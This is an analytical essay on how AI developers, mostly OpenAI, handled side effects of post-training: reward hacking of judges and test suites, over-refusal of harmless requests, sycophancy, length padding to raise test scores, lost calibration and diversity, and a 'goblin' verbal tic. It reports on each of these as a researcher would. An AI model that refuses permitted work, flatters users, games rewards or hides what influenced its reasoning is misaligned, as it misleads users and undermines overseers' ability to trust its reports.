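The larger change was to replace the learned reward with a verifiable one wherever possible, which leaves no disagreement for an ensemble to measure. A verifiable reward can still have loopholes, as when a program passes a weak test suite by handling only the cases the tests cover. The remedy is better tests, since rerunning the same ones wouldn't reveal the fault.

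Olmo 3 is the most informative case because its recipe is so complete. The recipe doesn't include an ensemble, so the team most likely didn't use one, and they reported no over-optimisation even without a KL penalty. That is the result one would hope for on mathematics and code, where the reward doesn't depend on a model's subjective ratings.

The commercial assistants are harder to judge. OpenAI could have used an ensemble to train GPT-4 without mentioning it in the technical report.

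Reward ensembles were therefore not entirely ignored. Researchers at OpenAI measured the problem, and Google tested the remedy thoroughly and probably used a related method that needed less compute. The distinctive part of the proposal, penalising answers on which several reward models disagree, has no documented use in a released model. This is unsurprising, because the favourable results came from small models, the most effective version multiplied the compute needed for pretraining, and even that version missed errors that a user would notice at a glance. For mathematics and code, verifiable rewards then replaced the approach.

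For advice, stories and conversation, no rule can check the answer, so training still depends on some model's judgement. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit a known weakness. The reward models failed badly on some of the 13 kinds of exploit covered. The paper's proposed remedy modifies a single reward model rather than using an ensemble. It uses a small set of example pairs to find the directions in the network's internal representation that separate exploits from good answers, then removes those directions from the weights that produce the score. This improved robustness in the paper's tests without retraining, but the developer needs examples of an exploit before removing it. Ensembles were attractive because they seemed able to catch exploits that nobody had thought of yet.

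## Side effects that developers did act on: refusals, flattery and length

Developers' documents show that they responded much more fully to three other side effects of post-training: refusals of harmless requests, flattery and answers longer than people needed. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which published GPT-4's calibration plots without describing a remedy, so it shows how one developer treated different problems, sometimes in the same model.

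### Refusing harmless requests

The OpenAI report that described the loss of calibration also described excessive refusal. OpenAI wrote that after RLHF its models could still give advice on committing crimes, but could also become too cautious, refusing innocuous requests or hedging excessively. When someone asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it declined because cigarettes are harmful. A later version warned against smoking but suggested discount tobacco shops, duty-free shops and online sellers.

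According to OpenAI, this can happen when the instructions to labellers are too vague, because labellers then rely on their own judgement and the reward model learns whatever they happen to favour. In a later OpenAI experiment, for example, some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*).

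For GPT-4, OpenAI added a second source of reward, its rule-based reward models. These classifiers receive the policy's answer, the written rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. They sort the answer into one of the rubric's categories, for example:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer that contains disallowed content
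- a safe answer that doesn't refuse

OpenAI rewarded refusals when the prompt asked for harmful content and answers when it knew the prompt was safe and answerable. Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a refusal 0.5 points above a helpful answer to the question about cigarettes. OpenAI could make the answer score higher by adding a 1-point bonus for answering, without collecting new comparisons.

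GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. Neither figure separately measures refusals of harmless requests. The two models differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much the classifiers contributed.

Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, later published a more refined version with code. They noticed that language models judge an answer more accurately when they get one narrow question at a time, so they broke the safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and training uses the total

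r_total(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is usually the probability the grader gives that statement i is true, and wᵢ is the statement's weight. Which statements count depends on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with some empathy. For example, the model should comply when a user asks whether a comment is hate speech, because the request is legitimate. If complying has a weight of 2 and refusing has a weight of −2, an answer that the grader thinks is 95% likely to comply and 5% likely to refuse gains 1.8 points, while a refusal with those probabilities reversed loses 1.8.

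To set the weights, the researchers had a model write answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, they might ask for one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The method needs a capable grader. The largest grader tested judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, but the smallest was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

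They compared three ways of training with an F1 score, which combines the share of safe behaviour s and the share of useful behaviour u:

F1 = 2su / (s + u)

The rule-based version scored 97.1, a version trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, and a version trained on human safety comparisons scored 91.7. By this measure, the human safety data did more harm than good. If the rule-based and human-data versions had been perfectly safe, their scores would mean they usefully answered about 94% and 85% of legitimate requests, respectively. But the rule-based version beat the helpfulness-only version by just 1.3 points, and the helpfulness-only version must have been safe at least 92% of the time to score that high. The safety part of the test may therefore have been fairly easy.

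OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another change, a form of training called "safe-completions" that teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe, instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden. A model that can only comply or refuse does badly on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI reports that the new training made GPT-5's reasoning model both safer and substantially more helpful than o3, which was trained to refuse forbidden requests. It saw the same pattern in controlled experiments, which are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in other respects.

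OpenAI was still measuring the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in September 2026. A chart in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Both measures are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety. OpenAI calls Astra's result a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that Astra did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

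Excessive refusal clearly reached the third level of uptake, because OpenAI named the training step and explained its purpose. It is less clear whether a model that refused too much would have failed OpenAI's release tests. Such a model would do well on the safety tests that could block a release, since these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, as the company wrote in May 2025.

OpenAI has also accepted more refusals where it considers the stakes high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It then trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially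 high-risk. The trade-off between safety and usefulness may have improved, but developers still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Outside researchers are also still working on the problem. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score of an ordinary reward model with that of a GPT-5-mini judge that discourages refusals. It also includes a five-point scale of refusal severity, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or turns down even safe related requests. Such a scale can register a hedged answer that omits key details, which a yes-or-no test might count as a success.

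### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is harder to notice than a refusal because it usually pleases the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in the comparisons used to train reward models. They described each pair of answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness data by 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that people preferred an answer, holding the other features constant. They assumed beforehand that each feature was equally likely to raise or lower that chance.

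The regression on those 23 features predicted 71.3% of the preferences it had not trained on, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that agreed with the user. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding. It re-examines Anthropic's data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and takes into account whether agreement was justified. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often appeared where the user deserved agreement. Preference data therefore don't teach flattery in every case, though RLHF can greatly amplify a modest preference among raters.

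OpenAI changed its practice about eighteen months after Sharma and colleagues published. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Users widely complained that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

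OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave an unusually detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

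A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make reinforcement learning start to favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. The flattering answer ends up 0.1 points behind if the signals are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.2 points ahead if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

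- Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it ran before a release measured sycophancy. It had research under way on related issues, such as emotional reliance, which it hadn't yet built into the release process.
- It had given the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. One of the things OpenAI tracks in such trials is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had trained on. The trial was therefore poorly suited to finding answers that users liked for bad reasons.
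- Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call". People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but they had no measurement strong enough to weigh against the user data when the decision came.

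The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions. Its examples were hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, but not calibration or output diversity. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

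A system prompt is easy to edit but influences a model less than post-training, so OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. It gave the model conversations that resembled real use, scored how sycophantic the responses were, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. (These figures come from the table in GPT-5's system card; a sentence in the card swaps the first two.) In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

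These are large improvements, but a model trained to lower a score will usually do well on tests that use a similar score. OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests used a different grader from the one used in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the immediate improvement but argues that training against a particular misbehaviour may in the long run teach a model to flatter in ways that users don't notice.

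OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes a test of health questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's idea but presented its conclusion as if it came from the clinical evidence alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about the patient's influence. The test measures whether a monitor can detect that influence, not how common it is, and the results don't link the concealment to training against sycophancy.

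A study published in *Science* in March 2026 suggests that the wider problem remains. As The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These averages don't show whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, so they don't contradict the fall that OpenAI measured, but a model can use less effusive language and still approve of bad behavior, such as lying to a friend.

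The team also ran experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single sycophantic response, people were up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the models that affirmed them. Giving the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. This matters for how developers test models, because some of OpenAI's testers had been watching style in April 2025.

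Users disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters them. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier, and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with part of the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a model that already leaned towards the second view would have replied much the same way.

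Sycophancy reached the third level of uptake with GPT-5. It also came closer to the fourth than the other cases, because OpenAI withdrew a model over it and promised to block future launches for the same reason. But withdrawing a model after release is different from requiring it to pass a test first, and OpenAI didn't publish a threshold with its promise.

There is weaker evidence that developers routinely measure sycophancy. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, has no section on it. The card does cover emotional reliance, for which OpenAI created a test set in October 2025 (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). In simulated conversations with difficult users, 95.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports a further improvement for Astra. Flattery can lead to emotional reliance, but a model that discourages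 reliance may still agree with whatever users say.

### Rewarding longer answers

Reward models can also favour length, as Google's experiments with reward ensembles showed. Tests of finished models can have the same bias. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to evaluate answers about health, grades each answer against a rubric. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so a model can raise its score by adding material, whether or not the reader needs it. Some of that material may be valuable, so a developer can't treat every long answer as bad. The Astra card notes that many other tests of open-ended answers share this weakness, and that long answers can raise scores without making a model safer or more useful.

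OpenAI therefore reports scores adjusted for length. With L for the length of the final answer in characters and c for the penalty rate, the rule is

adjusted score = raw score − c · (L − 2000) / 500

Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, and shorter ones gain them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adjustment rate c is 2.99 for the main HealthBench test, 3.92 for a harder version, 0.20 for a version called Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers work by clinicians. The table combines figures for the main test from the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards.

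| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the four models but the lowest adjusted score. Its answers were 45% longer than GPT-5's, yet its raw score was only 1.1 points higher. A developer who looked only at raw scores would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was slightly better on health and that the 2026 models, with their shorter answers, were much worse.

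Whether Astra improved on GPT-5 in this test also depends on the adjustment. Astra's adjusted score is 0.6 points higher than GPT-5's, but its raw score is 6.2 points lower. At half the penalty rate, GPT-5 would lead by 60.4 to 57.6. On HealthBench Professional, Astra leads by more than 17 points with or without the adjustment. It scored 64.7 after the adjustment and 68.2 before it, compared with 46.2 and 51.0 for GPT-5.

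No single penalty rate is right for every question. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may need 3,000 characters, while someone who asks for the normal range of a blood test needs one line. On the harder version of the test, cutting an answer from 2,000 to 1,500 characters adds 3.92 points, so a model can also raise its score by leaving out useful information, as long as the raw score falls by less than that. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the penalty in their prompts, which keeps them from shortening their answers in response to it during the test, but a developer could still choose, among several candidate models, one that writes too little.

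Length bias has reached the second level of uptake, routine measurement. OpenAI used the same length adjustment, with the same rates, in its July and September cards, and the July card gives adjusted scores for its main models back to GPT-5. OpenAI describes the adjustment as a way to make the measurement fairer, and neither card mentions a public failure like GPT-4o's.

It is harder to establish that OpenAI trained against length. The average HealthBench answer shrank from 4,222 characters with GPT-5.1 to 1,760 with Astra, and a drop that large was probably deliberate. But the system cards describe training only briefly and don't mention any step meant to shorten answers. The DAPO recipe penalises excessive length in solutions to mathematics problems, which is a separate issue from padding in ordinary conversation. Correcting a test score for length doesn't show whether the reward models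 used to train today's assistants still favour padding.

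## Why some findings were acted on and others were not

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect that the company repaired, though it was less serious than flattery. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more in their metaphors. Users complained in November 2025 that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

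ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins got worse with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problems without them.

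Mentions of goblins also spread to responses outside the personality, probably in part through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI reuses model outputs as training examples, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, which is the third level of uptake.

The table compares this case with the others. Several entries are judgement calls. The last column gives the highest level of response that developers' documents support: acknowledging the effect (1), measuring it routinely (2), training against it (3) or letting it block a release (4). Ensembles are a remedy, so their row describes overoptimisation, the side effect they were meant to fix.

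| Case | Main reports | Lowers a score developers compete on? | Visible in one answer? | Cost of the remedy | Cheaper substitute | Evidence | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost calibration | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | No | Usually a little accuracy, sometimes a lot | Partial: reducing hallucinations | Effect clear, role of each training stage unclear | 1 |
| Lost diversity in ordinary answers | Conjecture, academics | No | No | Some quality | Partial: asking for several answers | Effect clear, cause disputed | 1, in research papers |
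| Entropy collapse in reasoning training | ByteDance, Tsinghua | Yes | No | Almost nothing | None documented | Good | 3 |
| Overoptimisation (reward ensembles) | OpenAI, Google, academics | Yes | Often | Several reward models or pretraining runs | Early stopping, averaged weights, verifiable rewards | Problem clear, remedy mixed | None documented for penalising disagreement |
| Benchmark drops after RLHF | OpenAI | Yes | Rarely | Extra training on ordinary text | None documented | Good | 3 |
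| Refusing harmless requests | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | A grader and written rules | None documented | Good | 3 |
| Sycophancy | Researchers, then users | No | Often | A grader for sycophancy | Partial: system prompt | Effect clear, cause of the 2025 episode partly a guess | 3 |
| Excess length | Google, OpenAI | No, it can raise them | Yes | A correction to test scores | None needed | Good | 2 |
| Creature words | Users, OpenAI staff | No | No | Dropping a reward signal, filtering data | Partial: a line in the prompt | Good, but only OpenAI has the data | 3 |

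### Tests that grade one answer at a time

Average scores can miss mode collapse, because a model that writes the same excellent story 16 times gets the same average as one that writes 16 different excellent stories (Bajaj, 2026). In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj, an independent researcher, uses the title phrase for any situation in which a system is failing while every measure in use looks normal. During a collapse, the reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each output scores well because each one is good. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

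Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left the company in 2024, described the same problem in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called models "silently collapsed" because any single sample looks fine, and the repetition is visible only when one asks the same question ten times.

*Evaluation Blindness* makes an argument but gives no evidence about why particular developers left the problem alone. It also overstates how hidden the problem is. Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, where no available signal could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a known measure would reveal it but nobody runs it. Bajaj calls mode collapse structural, yet the paper's own remedy is a diversity test. Karouzos and colleagues found the collapse in Olmo 3 with existing measures and only 16 answers per prompt. The blindness is therefore incidental by Bajaj's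 definitions, and a developer could run the needed test in an afternoon.

Calibration fits the explanation less well than diversity does. A single answer can't show that a model is overconfident, but the Brier score is calculated for each answer separately, and its average gets worse when confidence stops matching accuracy. Popular benchmarks miss the problem because they don't measure confidence.

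The goblins are the clearest counterexample. OpenAI writes that a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming", and no evaluation flagged them. Users and employees who read many answers noticed the pattern anyway, and OpenAI acted. But goblins are easy to count once someone has noticed them. When a model reuses the same few plots, there is no word to search for, so people are less likely to notice and an investigator has more work to do.

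Sycophancy is a counterexample to the explanation that developers act on side effects they can see in a single answer. Flattery is often obvious in a single answer, but OpenAI's release tests missed it because none of them measured it.

Developers may be more likely to act on a problem that users can report than on one that only tests can measure. To reduce hallucinations in GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, along with further comparisons, and used them to train its reward models. Users could not have flagged poor calibration in this way, such as a token probability of 0.95 that should have been 0.80.

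### Confident answers look like good answers

Ordinary quality control will miss a side effect that people mistake for quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people mistake confidence for quality. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the quality rating.

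Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while false statements and distortions of the source text lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), presumably because refusals are obvious and factual errors take work to find. Ordinary ratings therefore already penalised refusals heavily, which helps to explain why developers dealt with them early.

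In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used a hidden instruction to tell the models to sound either authoritative or cautious. They checked a subset of the answers themselves to compare with the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded authoritative. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

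Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but that alone doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the tone on purpose.

Whether RLHF makes models more assertive is less certain. Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF model, with Cohere's Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning. For answers of equal rated quality, the Llama model sounded more assertive. The researchers, two of whom (out of three) worked at Cohere, rightly call the result preliminary, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. Casper and colleagues had suggested the same year that if confident-sounding answers from the base model tend to be correct, a reward model will learn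 to favor confidence, and the training will reinforce it.

Developers might lose users' trust by making an assistant hedge. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users' own answers more accurate, but made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. A company that tracks satisfaction would see the loss of trust but could easily miss the gain in accuracy.

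Hedges also need to fall mainly on wrong answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first added hedges only to the turns where the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, with no significant change on the correct ones. When hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors dropped from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns that were hedged dropped from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedges, people would therefore accept about 11 fewer wrong answers and 11 or 12 fewer right ones. This is a rough estimate, since the changes under the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, but it suggests that an assistant needs decent calibration before hedging helps users much.

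Models already rarely hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of how models express uncertainty, including one by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to be helpful and decisive at the expense of expressing uncertainty. Another study found that the confidence that models stated in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

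The preference for assertive answers therefore explains well how overconfidence arises and why raters don't object to it, but it doesn't explain as well why developers who knew about the problem left it alone. People also like flattery and long answers, yet OpenAI trained against flattery and corrected its health scores for length. Command 52B also got good ratings while being less assertive, which shows that quality doesn't require an assertive tone.

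### What a remedy costs

Compute is a good explanation for why developers did not visibly adopt ensembles, since the most effective version multiplied the amount needed for pretraining. The drawback of training for calibration is harder to predict. In the tests of CALIBER and RLCR, rewarding accurate confidence usually lowered accuracy by less than two points, but in one case it lowered accuracy by 17, so a developer could reasonably worry about a large loss.

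Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute, which makes Olmo, describes the trade-off in similar terms. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he explains why models write dull prose, a complaint that overlaps with lost diversity. He writes that developers balance many goals in preference training and that "style isn't a leading objective". Style is also harder to measure than other goals, so developers are less likely to optimise it. He sees no market incentive to build a model that writes great prose, and he believes no company would give up mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose.

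Karpathy explained the loss of diversity in almost the same way. He told Patel that most of the tasks people want from models "don't actually demand diversity", and that variety is harder to work with and evaluate. He thought developers could probably raise a model's entropy during training, but that a model pushed too far might drift into rare words or a language of its own. But he thought neglecting diversity was short-sighted, because collapsed models produce poor synthetic training data, and said the labs should possibly "try harder".

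Fixing a side effect also takes staff time. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing, he said it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his explanation: "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." By this account, even a fix that needs no extra compute takes staff away from other work.

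The harms of a remedy are also easier to measure than its benefits. A developer can see a two-point drop on a coding test at once, but may not detect a small gain in how much people like the answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) finds that most comparisons between models have small preference margins and far too few judgements to detect them. If people preferred the repaired model 52% of the time, the standard formula gives about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with fewer than 200 if they preferred it 60% of the time. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means the test was too small, not that the models are equally good. A developer who didn't allow for this would conclude that the remedy had only made the model worse.

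The burden of applying remedies does not easily explain why nobody documents using simple ones such as temperature scaling. A developer that lets its customers see token probabilities could publish a suitable temperature with almost no effort. OpenAI also took on larger burdens elsewhere when it built graders and rubrics to reduce refusals and accepted cybersecurity safeguards that get in the way of harmless users.

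Cost seems to matter most when the problem doesn't lower a score that developers compete on. All four problems in the table that do lower such a score got a response. Developers trained directly against three of them and handled the fourth, overoptimisation, by means other than ensembles. The other five got a mixed response. OpenAI trained against sycophancy and creature words and corrected for length, but developers did little more than acknowledge the problems with calibration and ordinary diversity. Lambert mentions the Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a possible exception for writing. He infers from the results that the team must have put careful work into the models' style.

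### When a substitute was available

Verifiable rewards made ensembles unnecessary for much of the training in mathematics and code. They did not help with stories or advice, where a model still has to judge the answer and can get it wrong. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a language model judged students' solutions and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks.

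Karpathy said that a developer can add that string to the judge's training data as an example of a bad answer, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He estimated that a developer might be able to train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not 100 or 1,000. He told the story from memory and didn't name the model. If it is typical, the problem that ensembles were meant to solve remained in 2025 wherever a rule couldn't check the answer. A second judge might well have given "dhdhdhdh" a low score, so disagreement between the judges would have been a useful warning here, though it would not catch errors that both share.

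A substitute only partly explains why developers neglected ensembles. It accounts for mathematics and code, but developers don't document ensembles for other tasks either. They may have found other protections for those tasks, such as stopping training early or collecting fresh comparisons.

In other cases, developers changed training even though they had an easier substitute. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's system prompt to discourage flattery within hours, but it still trained GPT-5 to avoid flattery. It treated the goblins the same way. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, as a stopgap and made the lasting changes in training.

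Reducing hallucinations is the nearest substitute for improving calibration. It addresses the part of the problem that customers can see, because they notice false answers but not the model's confidence in them. This probably lowered demand for better calibration, even though the two problems are different.

### Findings weaker than their reputation

Some of the evidence was weaker than it seemed. The best-known early post about mode collapse attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, but OpenAI hadn't trained that model with RLHF. In a controlled study, Kirk and colleagues found the loss of diversity in summaries but not in responses to general instructions, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss comes from the supervised fine-tuning data. Developers therefore had some reason to doubt that changing the reinforcement learning would restore variety.

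Researchers in 2023 also disagreed about how bad the loss was. Casper and colleagues classed mode collapse, including GPT-4's lost calibration, as a tractable problem, which better methods could address without abandoning RLHF. They added that collapse can be beneficial. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is "yes", they thought it better for the model to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" in 90% of its replies and "no" in 10%. If the 90% is accurate, a model that always leans towards "yes" is also right more often, 90% of the time compared with 82% for a model that samples its answer (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

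Casper and colleagues' example only works if the wording expresses the uncertainty that the repeated answers no longer show. The studies of hedging suggest that assistants mostly dropped words like "probably" as well. Casper and colleagues also noted that collapse does harm when people want a mix of outputs, such as a balance of men and women in a set of stories.

Casper and colleagues were right that the problem was tractable, at least on small models. Researchers have since published several methods that restore some variety or calibration. But the survey did not claim that developers would use them, and a problem with a known solution can easily remain a low priority. Casper and colleagues also suggested tracking disagreement in a reward ensemble to detect overoptimisation. This requires less trust in the ensemble than training on its scores, but developers' documents show no more sign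 of it.

Weak evidence is a poor explanation for why the loss of calibration led to no visible change in training. OpenAI measured the loss on its own model, published the plots and called the damage significant. The only thing left unclear was how much each training stage contributed, and similar uncertainty didn't stop OpenAI from acting on sycophancy. A week after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had already withdrawn the model, though it could offer only an "early assessment" that several changes had combined to cause the problem.

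Knowing the cause affected which repairs were possible. OpenAI could remove the Nerdy reward, which was behind the goblins, only after an audit had identified it. Nobody has found a single faulty signal behind overconfidence or lost diversity, and there may not be one, since maximising average reward concentrates probability even when the reward is accurate. Developers can't simply remove that objective, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward.

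### Public failures

The GPT-4o episode best supports the view that developers act when a failure embarrasses them. Researchers had published on sycophancy since at least 2022, but OpenAI promised to test for it before releases only after many users complained.

Before that launch, the developer gave good metrics more weight than the testers' unease. In an Interconnects post on the episode, Lambert writes that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky" by comparison. After a public failure, testers' unease carries more weight because there is evidence to support it.

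But developers also acted when there was no scandal. OpenAI fixed the benchmark drops in InstructGPT after finding them in its own tests, and it reduced GPT-4's refusals before releasing the model. The DAPO team dealt with entropy collapse because their training runs were failing. Users did complain about the goblins, but people mostly found them funny.

Public failures can also lead developers to make a different fix from the one researchers had in mind. Bajaj recounts that in 2023 a New York attorney filed a legal brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. This was as much a failure of overconfidence as of accuracy, since a warning beside each citation might have prompted him to check. But people called it a hallucination, and developers went on to measure hallucination, while no comparable pressure forced them to publish calibration results.

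Lost diversity is even less likely to cause a scandal, because each user sees only one story, and it is acceptable. The closest public complaint was about quality. At the event where Altman made his admission, a questioner said users had found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman said that later versions would hopefully write much better, but a model can become easier to read without its output becoming more varied.

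### Repairs that nobody announced

Developers sometimes change their training without saying so. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected users to find the change subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The public learned about the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from OpenAI's explanation of what had gone wrong. If the update had gone well, OpenAI might never have disclosed that reward. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to list their known limitations.

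OpenAI also did not disclose its goblin fix right away. It found the first signs of the problem in November 2025, retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and published its account on April 29. Anyone who surveyed its documents in early April would have wrongly concluded that it had ignored the problem.

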